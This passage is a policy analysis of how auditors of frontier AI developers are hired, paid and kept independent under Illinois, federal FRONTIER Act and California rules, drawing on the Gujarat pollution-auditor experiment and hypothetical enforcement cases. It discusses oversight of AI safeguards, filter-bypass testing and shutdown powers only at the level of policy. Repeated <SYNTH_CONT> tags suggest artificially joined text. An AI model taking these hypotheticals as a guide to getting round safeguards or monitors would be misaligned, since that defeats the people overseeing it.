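An assessor can choose not to check a developer's records with that developer's own AI model, but it can't so easily avoid taking the developer's money. Under the Illinois law and both parts of the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its assessor and would normally pay it, so the assessor's income depends on the company it is supposed to criticize.

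### How money can bend a finding

Suppose a very large developer with the nine-in-ten biological threshold needs an IVO. It interviews three licensed firms and asks how each would judge the threshold. Two think it is too high and the third sees no problem, so the developer hires the third. The government will receive a favourable report that the other two firms would not have signed, even though nobody has lied or taken a bribe.

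Shopping for an assessor can greatly raise a developer's chance of approval. If each of three assessors independently had an even chance of approving a developer's safeguards, a developer assigned one at random would win approval half the time. A developer that could learn all three views before choosing would find at least one willing assessor 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, of the time. Shopping around helps most where honest assessors disagree, which makes adequacy reviews more vulnerable than compliance audits, though a developer could still look for an auditor with a lenient interpretation of "substantially complied".

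Once hired, the assessor has a financial reason to keep the developer as a client. An IVO that earned $3.3 million a year from each of two developers would lose half its income if one left. It could protect that income without writing anything false, by calling a serious weakness minor or accepting a promise where it would normally ask for proof.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that this pressure matters. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

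A large accounting firm could easily absorb the loss of a $1 million audit, but if it also sold the same developer $20 million of consulting, a harsh audit would put that income at risk too. Individual assessors also have reasons to be lenient. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may not want to embarrass a future manager, and one who has just left it may be judging safeguards that friends built.

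### What the rules forbid

The Illinois legislation and the FRONTIER Act have the same conflict-of-interest rules for their annual audits. The recurring review has different rules, and California has two more sets for the auditors it registers or credentials.

| | Illinois and federal annual audits | FRONTIER Act recurring review | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | No financial interest in either direction | Independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | No operational or management dependence |
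| Pay tied to results | Banned | Left to regulations | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Reviewing one's own work | Not mentioned | Left to regulations | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Staff who came from the developer | Report must list conflicts | IVO must audit its own staff and leadership | 12-month wait if they worked on the subject of the audit | General conflict rules |
| Staff who leave for the developer | Not mentioned | Left to regulations | No job talks during the audit | General conflict rules |
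| Sources of funding | Not mentioned | IVO must report them | Not mentioned | IVO must report relevant changes every year |

The annual-audit rules prevent the most blatant abuses, such as a bonus for a clean report. They do much less to reduce an auditor's fear of losing the contract, because a developer can pay the full fee for a harsh audit and hire a different auditor the next year.

Neither text defines "financial interest". The phrase clearly covers shares, but it might not cover a consulting contract, which pays the auditor without giving it a stake in the developer. The ban applies to the developer and the "third party", which probably means the audit firm, so if the lead auditor personally owned $200,000 of the developer's shares, the firm might only have to disclose this in its report.

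For the recurring review, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require each IVO to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a material change compromised that independence. IVOs would report their funding and revenue, and the lead partner would certify in each report that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would also cover the IVOs' independence.

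These checks go further than the annual-audit rules, but the independence test is hard to apply. An IVO funded by developers' fees is not independent of the AI industry in the ordinary sense, and the bill provides no other income. The Under Secretary would probably have to judge independence by other ties, such as investments, donations and directors. Limiting the share of income from any one client would not work well, because even an IVO that served all five very large developers equally would get 20% of its fees from each.

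Section 5 also omits the annual audit's explicit bans on financial interests and results-based pay. The Under Secretary would almost certainly add them by regulation, but putting them in the Act would be safer.

The bill gives IVOs a reason not to be too lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified lack acceptable mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the weakness and recommended adequate repairs, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. IVOs may protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could leave officials unable to tell which ones matter.

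The bill's legal immunity discourages honest criticism because it would protect a lenient IVO from victims more than it would protect a strict one from its own client. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue an IVO that had assessed the model, except over willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. But the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so a developer could still sue over a harsh report that reduced its sales. Standard contracts in which developers waived such claims would help.

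### California's rules on people and past work

The final law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), has the broadest rule on side business. It bans any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the assessor's independence. The $20 million consulting contract would very likely violate it, but a reasonable audit fee does not count as a conflict by itself.

AB 1405 also bans auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. A firm that helped a developer write its biological threshold could not later audit that threshold. This rule would be awkward for an IVO, which has to recommend corrective actions and then judge them. An IVO that told a developer to lower its threshold to three in ten would be reluctant to admit six months later that three in ten was still too high. A different IVO could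 check the most important corrective actions.

The 12-month cooling-off rule covers only people coming from the developer. An auditor can't assign someone to a subject they had material responsibility for at the developer during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. Under the final law, individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit, but they can once it ends. The state agency could restore the 12-month wait, because it may adopt additional standards of independence.

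Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of these independence rules. But the law lets people report misconduct by any registered auditor to the state, and it bars all registered auditors, including accountants, from retaliating against employees who do so. A junior evaluator could, for example, report a manager who had softened a finding.

SB 813 lets independent verification organizations (IVOs) charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but bars payment that depends on the result. The working groups that help develop the state's criteria for IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge is useful, but including them also gives the industry a say in who may assess it.

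None of these audit and licensing provisions requires random assignment of assessors, payment from a common pool or compulsory rotation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, and standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

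The Under Secretary could probably require rotation as a conflict-of-interest rule. Congress would probably have to change the bill to add random assignment or a common pool, because the current text requires the developer to "retain" an IVO and authorizes no fee to pay for assessments.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

The best evidence for assigning and paying auditors differently comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

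The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But the regulator rarely checked the auditors' work. Plants told the researchers they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

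Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system in an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
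| Independent re-checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The researchers also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had put only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the re-checks put 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

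The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. When the same audit firm worked under both systems at once, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system. This suggests that the incentives changed auditors' behaviour, and that the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for those plants, so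 honest reports gave them the most reason to clean up.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began in the second year, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. Rotation alone was not enough, since the old system already had a three-year limit.

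The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results might weaken over time if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Five developers instead of 473 plants

The easiest part of the Gujarat system to transfer would be assigning auditors at random, so that developers could not choose their own. In the earlier example, this would lower the chance of a favourable report from 87.5% to 50%. Random assignment would work even with a small pool of IVOs. If one of three were lenient, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting it.

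But drawing a new IVO at random every year would waste much of what the previous one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to understand the client. For an AI developer, three years might be reasonable. An official could choose the IVO instead, which would make it easier to match specialists to risks but would expose the official to lobbying.

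A common pool would be easy to run with so few developers. Under the earlier staffing assumptions, ten full-depth assessments a year would cost about $17 million. Having another assessor repeat two of them in full would raise the total to $20 million, or $4 million per developer. The government could collect the money and pay the IVOs at rates fixed in advance.

The re-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney a few days apart. An auditor's claim that a biological test came before a release is almost as easy to check, but a judgement that a threshold is low enough is harder because honest IVOs can disagree about it.

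This limits how well re-checks would deter lenient reports. Suppose an IVO has *n* equally valuable clients, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing a client by 30 percentage points. The IVO then loses 0.3 of a client on average by being honest. Suppose also that it loses its licence, and so all *n* clients, whenever someone exposes a lenient report. An IVO that cared only about money would be honest if the chance of exposure were above 0.3/*n*, which is 30% with one client and 15% with two.

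If officials re-checked one report in five, an IVO with two clients would need to believe that a re-check would expose leniency at least 75% of the time. That is plausible for a false statement about a test date, but much less plausible for an optimistic estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, which the IVO could defend as an honest judgement.

Paying IVOs for accuracy would have the same problem and could do harm, because an IVO paid for agreeing with a re-checker would have a reason to use the re-checker's methods and repeat its mistakes. It would be better to pay all IVOs the same fee and re-check the parts of their assessments that others can measure, such as how often testers get past a filter.

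A government laboratory or a university that does not sell assessments would be a better choice to do the re-checks than rival IVOs, which might exaggerate each other's faults to win business or agree to go easy on each other. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the re-checks, and the state's rules barred those colleges from auditing the plants in the experiment.

A small market has one possible advantage. Duflo and colleagues think auditors may care more about their reputations when there are few of them, though they add that this has not reliably kept American reporting honest. With five clients, a reputation for leniency could also be valuable, because the developers would probably learn which IVO was easy to satisfy long before the public did.

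### Familiarity and frequent contact

Random assignment and central payment would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work, but the assessor could still grow fond of the people there. This danger is greater in a recurring review because the contact is more frequent. An annual auditor might spend a few weeks with a developer, while an embedded assessor could spend most of the year.

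Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, expects Anthropic's embedded evaluators to join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticize people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

These are expert opinions about a plan that had hardly started, and the Gujarat experiment can't settle the question. It showed that auditors with conflicts of interest could become more honest when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, which gave them little time to become friends with the staff.

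Frequent contact also makes deception harder. An assessor who knows the engineers and the systems is more likely to notice when an explanation doesn't fit, and a developer would have to keep up a false story every day rather than for one visit. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring depended on that kind of knowledge, but it took one person only three weeks on site, so assessors may get much of the benefit without staying on site permanently.

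Other fields rotate individual assessors to limit their familiarity with the people they assess, while the assessing organization keeps its knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site. In American financial auditing, the lead partner on a public company's audit must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay. Nuclear inspectors are also more independent than IVOs and accountants because the plant doesn't hire them and can't dismiss them.

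An IVO could replace a third of its team at each developer every year. In a team of nine, six people would always have at least a year's experience with the company, and nobody would stay longer than three years. But specialists are scarce. A biologist leaving one developer would have only four others to go to, and those companies' competitors would worry about the secrets the biologist carried. A short gap between assignments would help, but it would also make scarce specialists unavailable during that time.

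METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that an outside assessor can stay critical through repeated contact with a developer. But METR takes no fee, and most of that criticism came before its staff had desks at the company, so we can infer little from it about how a paid IVO would behave after two years there. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic could withdraw. An IVO would have a legal right to access but could still lose its contract.

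The power to redact gives a developer further influence. Anthropic has promised not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since a report could contain instructions for getting past a safeguard. Edwards argues more persuasively that decisions about what to redact will be political and commercial. A developer that alone decides what is dangerous to publish can easily persuade itself that an embarrassing passage is dangerous.

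Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in an IVO's report. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified. The IVO would have no formal right to request this review, although it knows what the developer removed. Giving it that right would be a simple improvement.

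The Under Secretary could remove some of the pressure on the IVO by requiring a single three-year contract that the developer could not end early or renew. The developer then could not drop the IVO over a harsh report or reward a gentle one with another term. The IVO would still have to find its next client among the other four developers, all of whom could have read its reports.

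## What follows a bad finding

An assessor can lose its next client by writing a critical report, so it matters whether the report changes anything at the developer. Suppose the FRONTIER Act has passed, the Illinois audit law is still in force, and one developer is large enough to fall under both. The developer promises in its framework to screen every customer request for help with pathogens. On 1 March 2029, engineers turn the filter off for large business customers, who have complained that it slows down their software. The filter is still off on 1 October, when an outside assessor delivers a report describing the lapse.

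### The finding in Illinois

The Illinois auditor would deliver the report only to the developer. The developer would have until 31 October to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would have a good reason to redact this finding, because naming the unprotected customers while the filter is off would show an attacker whose account to steal.

Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the law gives them access only "with redactions", so they would get the same copy as the public. They might learn that the auditor had found a material deviation, but not that it involved a biological filter. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably get one during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

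Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. Failing to follow the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The Act has no rule for counting a violation that continues for months. If a court treated the seven months as one violation, the developer would owe at most $1 million, which could be less than it earned by satisfying those customers.

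The penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions, so the Attorney General might need another law to get a court to order the filter back on.

### If the developer disputes the finding

The developer might argue that its promise never covered business customers. The auditor can refuse to change the report and can explain the disagreement in it. The developer may redact the report for the reasons the Act allows, but may not rewrite it. A developer's summary that claimed full compliance would probably break the ban on misleading statements.

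The auditor has no clear way to tell the state about a misleading summary. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements, and the Act's whistleblower protections apply to a "covered employee" responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents. The definition doesn't specify whose employee, so an auditor's staff could try to claim protection, but most of the section concerns people who work for the developer. A careful auditor would negotiate a contract that allowed it to correct the summary publicly and speak to the Attorney General.

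A developer that expected a bad report could also dismiss the auditor before receiving it. The period for publishing the report would then never start, and the developer could hire someone else for that year's audit. American public companies must disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. Illinois could adopt the same rule for AI audits.

### The same finding under the federal bill

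Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, breaking the framework would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A violation lasting the 214 days from 1 March to 1 October could therefore bring a penalty of up to $214 million, compared with perhaps $1 million in Illinois. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the filter back on.

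The maximum penalty would seriously threaten even a large company and could ruin a smaller one. A developer can qualify for the annual audit with just over $50 million in revenue over three years, about a quarter of the maximum penalty. The bill gives courts no factors for choosing a smaller amount, whereas Illinois at least ties the penalty to severity.

Attorneys general of states that opted in could sue too, normally after notifying the federal government. This would help if federal officials were reluctant to act. But a state could not sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and a later federal case would suspend one the state had started. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue and settle cheaply, and the settlement might end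 the state's case.

The penalties are the same whether an annual auditor or an IVO discovers the lapse, but officials would learn more from the IVO. The Under Secretary would receive its full report on the same day as the developer, and the Attorney General could request the unredacted text and the evidence behind it. Unlike the annual auditor, the IVO could also refer violations of the recurring-review rules, such as a refusal to give it access, directly to federal and participating state attorneys general.

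| | Illinois annual audit | FRONTIER Act annual audit | FRONTIER Act recurring review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials entitled to the full report | None | Under Secretary | Under Secretary; Attorney General on request |
| Grounds for redacting | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Same as the federal audit, but with personal privacy in place of other laws |
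| Limit on redactions | "Necessary" | None stated | "Reasonably necessary" |
| Way to challenge a redaction | Attorney General sues | No review procedure in the bill | Under Secretary reviews it within 30 days of an official's request |
| Who can sue | State Attorney General | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Same as the federal audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Same as the federal audit |

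Under the federal bill's audit rules, the Attorney General, who would bring any case against a developer, is entitled only to the redacted report. A developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The two offices would presumably share it, but the bill should give both the same access.

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" could also cover most of what a safety assessor writes about. A developer could argue that any description of its pathogen filter, even the fact that it was off, revealed such a mechanism. In an IVO report, that argument should fail once the filter was back on, because hiding the old lapse would no longer be reasonably necessary. The federal audit has no "reasonably necessary" test, though the Under Secretary could set standards for justifying redactions.

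If the Under Secretary rejected a redaction in an IVO report, the bill would not explicitly order the developer to publish the missing text. But the developer must publish a properly redacted copy, so refusing would probably expose it to the daily penalty. State attorneys general might struggle to challenge a redaction because it's unclear whether they would receive the full report. One provision lets them opt in to receiving the IVO's reports, while another requires the developer to send them the redacted version.

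### Emergency orders

The finding would become more urgent if the IVO discovered that someone was using an unfiltered account to work on a pathogen. If it determined that the model's poor safeguards posed an *imminent catastrophic risk*, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but would not have to act on the referral or answer it by any deadline.

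An order could restrict part of a developer's business until a missing safeguard was restored. For example, the Secretary could ban the developer from serving large business customers until its filter was running again, without affecting other customers. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could evade the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

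| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with facts and reasons |
| Developer's chance to respond | Before the order, unless the risk is too urgent | Hearing on the provisional order, if the developer asks for one |
| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable after a new finding |
| Review | Hearing at the Commerce Department | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
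| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 5 October. The developer would have until 15 October to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have up to 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the decision came on 14 November, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A second provisional order would require materially different facts, so the Secretary couldn't avoid the stricter test by renewing the first one.

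During those 45 days, the developer could go to court only with a constitutional claim. The Secretary could also appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would judge it. A mistaken order that stopped all sales for 45 days would cost a developer earning $10 billion a year from one model about $1.2 billion. But if a court suspended the order for a month while it studied the evidence, a dangerous model could stay in use during that time. Because a quick decision is needed, the short limit on provisional orders seems a reasonable compromise.

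A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary would answer within 14 days. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could face ten years in prison.

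The public might never hear about a provisional order, although Congress would receive a copy within three days. Keeping the order confidential could make sense while a safeguard was broken, but afterwards customers should be able to find out that the government had restricted the model they were using.

The bill does not make clear how serious a risk must be to justify an order. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, any model that posed such a risk today would qualify, even if the chance of disaster in the next year was one in 200. A court or a cautious Secretary would probably interpret "imminent" more strictly. The sponsors should clarify in the definition whether the danger must be close in time.

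### Advice the developer can ignore

The missing filter is a breach of the framework, so the government can penalize the developer without an emergency. A weak promise is harder to deal with, as in the earlier example of the developer that refused to lower its nine-in-ten biological threshold. The Under Secretary would receive the IVO's opinion that the threshold was inadequate, but section 5 would not clearly require anyone to act on that opinion.

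The developer could face penalties of $1 million a day for failing to respond to the IVO's recommendations, denying the IVO access or misrepresenting its plans. None of these penalties applies to leaving a corrective action undone, so the developer could avoid them by replying on time that it intended to do nothing.

This also makes it safer for a developer to refuse honestly than to promise a change. If a developer agreed to lower its threshold and then didn't, the IVO would have to issue a supplemental report once it determined that the earlier statement was no longer accurate, and the Attorney General might argue that the developer had never meant to keep its word. A developer that refused from the start would face neither problem.

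An extra assessment would only confirm what the developer had already admitted, but a provision on rulemaking might let the Under Secretary require changes. Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If "corrective action" means changes by the developer, as it does elsewhere in the bill, these rules could require a developer to follow some recommendations. Section 5 supports this reading by referring to "corrective action obligations", although it never sets any out. But section 3(c) concerns the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and only IVOs are licensed, so a developer could argue that the rules were meant to make IVOs correct their own mistakes.

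Even if the Under Secretary could require action, the penalty for refusing would be uncertain. Section 5's daily penalty applies to violations of certain subsections, not to violations of a rule made under section 3. The Under Secretary might do better to use the minimum requirements for frameworks. These could require every very large developer to promise in its framework to carry out its IVO's corrective actions unless the Under Secretary accepted its reasons for refusing. A developer that broke this promise would violate its own framework, which carries the $1 million daily penalty. Developers might challenge the rule in court, so it would be safer for Congress to write the duty into the bill.

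Fathom also wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom promotes the IVO model, so it has an interest in giving IVOs' advice more force, but it is right about this gap in the government's powers. IVO B in the earlier example estimated a one-in-200 yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. A risk that high would fail the bill's standard by a wide margin, yet the Secretary might hesitate to call the attack imminent.

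The main objection to binding recommendations is that they could let private firms steer AI development. An IVO that required a lower threshold could delay a release by months, even if another competent IVO would have approved the model. The developer might have little chance to challenge that judgement, and nobody elected the firm that made it. American courts have also limited Congress's power to let private bodies make binding rules for an industry.

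One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases likes the bill partly because it builds auditing and disclosure "rather than micromanaging model development". At the December panel that Keith reported, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said lawmakers should define what an audit would measure, and against which standards, before they require one. This matters more if a developer must obey the result, because the bill's test of benefits against risks leaves so much to the assessor's judgment.

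A public official could make the final decision instead. The IVO would recommend a lower threshold, the developer would respond, and the Under Secretary would decide whether to require the change and by when. The developer could appeal to a court, and would face daily penalties only if it ignored a final decision. The Under Secretary could allow a few months to repair a model already in use, but it would be reasonable to require that an unreleased model be repaired before release.

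### A rival shutdown bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

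This power would not help with the nine-in-ten threshold, because it depends on an incident and not on an assessor's warning. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, because that attack began in an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

The two bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that section of the Act. If Congress passed both bills without that reference, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was unenforceable in the kind of emergency it was meant for.

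### What the assessor has at stake

An IVO could lose its licence over a model that had never harmed anyone, because another IVO's assessment might be enough to show that the model lacked acceptable mitigation. The first IVO would then have to prove that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Careful work alone does not protect an IVO from losing its licence. Suppose an IVO spent months testing a filter and found no way past it, and researchers then invented a completely new attack. The IVO might lose its licence for failing to report a weakness that nobody knew about. Another IVO that had done little testing could keep its licence if it had included "novel attacks on the filter" in a long list of possible weaknesses and recommended an adequate repair.

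That last condition discourages the vaguest warnings, since an IVO can't protect itself just by writing that a filter might fail. But it could still list 40 minor worries and recommend an expensive repair for each. The developer would probably make some of the repairs and ignore the rest. If an ignored weakness later proved serious, the IVO could point to its list.

The IVO also wants to keep its client. It could satisfy both the client and the Under Secretary with a mild overall verdict and a long appendix of warnings. The report would look favourable to the public, and the appendix would protect the IVO if the verdict turned out wrong.

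The Under Secretary could make these lists more useful by requiring IVOs to rank the weaknesses and estimate the probability that each is serious. An IVO that gave 40 weaknesses a 5% chance each should expect about two to prove serious. If none did in report after report, officials would know that it was exaggerating. This check would work best for weaknesses that testers can verify, such as ways to bypass a filter. A developer's repairs would hide some of the evidence, so testers would need to examine a sample of weaknesses before they were fixed.

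Revocation may also be too severe to use often. If only three firms had licences, revoking one could leave that firm's clients without an assessor. An official might tolerate mediocre work to avoid that. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine. A smaller sanction, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use. Section 3(c)(4) might allow the Under Secretary to require an IVO to correct its methods before revoking its licence.

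The IVO's immunity would leave victims of a catastrophe little chance of holding it responsible. A company that lost $2 billion of property could recover nothing from the IVO, because the exception for wilful misconduct covers only death and serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other treatments in public health emergencies. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, but they could not demand the IVO's internal documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance would be protected from liability as a matter of law.

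Some protection is reasonable. An IVO with $7 million in yearly fees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. A firm with $10 million in assets also wouldn't be much more careful under the threat of a billion-dollar judgment than a $10 million one, because the firm would lose everything either way. But the bill removes the smaller threat too. Congress could let victims sue IVOs for gross negligence and cap damages at a few years' fees, which would give IVOs a reason to be careful whether or not they had predicted the exact flaw.

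The immunity does not extend to annual auditors, even though they answer an easier question. Illinois doesn't let private parties sue under its Act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. An auditor who negligently reported that the filter was on could therefore face an ordinary lawsuit, while an IVO that made the same mistake would probably be immune if a catastrophe followed. The developer would get no immunity under either text.

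### California's voluntary audit

California does not require audits and relies on the risk of lawsuits to encourage developers to get them. Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from a model, a past audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Suppose a California audit found the pathogen filter off and the developer turned it back on within a day. If someone later sued over an attack that got past the repaired filter, the audit would help show that the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer had ignored the finding, the audit could help the victims show that the developer knew about the danger. AB 1405 requires the report to include remediation measures for the problems it identifies, so the developer could hardly claim that it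 didn't know how to fix the filter.

The developer would therefore have a strong reason to act on a bad finding, even though the audit itself carries no fine. But a developer that expected a bad finding would also have a reason not to commission an audit, so the companies with the weakest safeguards could be the least likely to volunteer.

The legal benefit may also be too small to make a developer pay for a thorough audit. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion lawsuit over a catastrophe, and a $1 million annual audit would reduce its chance of losing by five percentage points. The audit would save it $500,000 a year on average, half of what the audit costs. Lawsuits over everyday harms are more likely and could make an audit worthwhile, but they would encourage the developer to have auditors look at those harms first.

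## Ways to combine annual audits with more frequent reviews

California lets developers decide whether to pay for an audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers pay for both annual audits and recurring reviews. Under section 6, a very large frontier developer would have to meet every requirement for smaller developers as well as its own. It would get at least three outside reports a year, from one audit and at least two reviews by an independent verification organization (IVO).

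### Where the two federal checks overlap

| Question | Annual auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes, though section 5 does not list this among the IVO's tasks |
| Do senior safety staff have real power? | Yes, as part of internal controls | Yes, as part of governance |
| Is the biological threshold low enough? | No | Yes |
| Would the filter stop a determined customer? | No | Yes |
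| Did the developer report incidents within 72 hours? | Only if its framework promises this | Not required |

The overlap would take up scarce specialists' time. If an IVO spent a fifth of each 30-person-month assessment on facts that the annual auditor also checks, two assessments a year at five developers would include 60 person-months of repeated work. That is the work of nearly seven of the 33 full-time assessors in the earlier estimate. To avoid all of this repetition, the auditor would have to do half its work by the middle of the year, because an audit of last year's conduct is little help to an IVO reporting in July.

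The bill doesn't require the two assessors to share their work, but each could probably ask the developer for the other's report, since both have a right to records they reasonably need. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could specify when an IVO may rely on an audit.

The bill also doesn't clearly stop one firm from doing both jobs. A single firm would save time on interviews and access, but two firms can expose each other's mistakes. If the auditor reported full compliance in January and the IVO found in the same month that the filter had been off since March, the Under Secretary would know the auditor had missed something. It seems better to keep the firms separate and let them share records but reach their own conclusions.

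A developer too small to need an IVO could still use its framework to combine the annual audit with something like more frequent reviews. The framework must describe how the developer uses a third party to assess its safeguards. If the developer promised an outside test every six months, the annual auditor would have to check that the tests took place. The Under Secretary might be able to make this promise a minimum requirement. The auditor still wouldn't judge the quality of the tests, but someone outside the company would have tried to get past the safeguards.

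### How public companies combine audits and reviews

American public companies have combined annual audits with quarterly reviews for decades. The same accounting firm normally audits the annual accounts and reviews the accounts for each of the first three quarters. The reviews follow AS 4105, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies.

An audit of a company's accounts gives *reasonable assurance*, which means high but not absolute confidence that they contain no material misstatement. The auditor states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. The PCAOB says the aim of a quarterly review "differs significantly from that of an audit". A review gives *limited assurance*, and the accountant says only that they are not aware of any material changes the accounts need.

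| Procedure | Yearly audit | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| Ask managers about the figures | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the figures with earlier periods and expectations | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect invoices, contracts and other records | Yes | No |
| Confirm balances with banks or customers | Yes | No |
| Test whether internal controls work | Yes | No |
| Look for evidence to support managers' answers | Yes | Not normally |

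The lighter reviews depend on the full audit. The PCAOB expects the accountant to know enough about the company to identify likely misstatements and choose the right questions, and much of that knowledge comes from auditing the company. If an answer or a figure looks wrong, the accountant has to investigate further.

The FRONTIER Act reverses this pattern. Its annual audit is the lighter check, and every six-monthly report must contain a detailed assessment of adequacy. King compares the audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether it answers the question, and the IVO's review to judging whether the essay's argument is sound.

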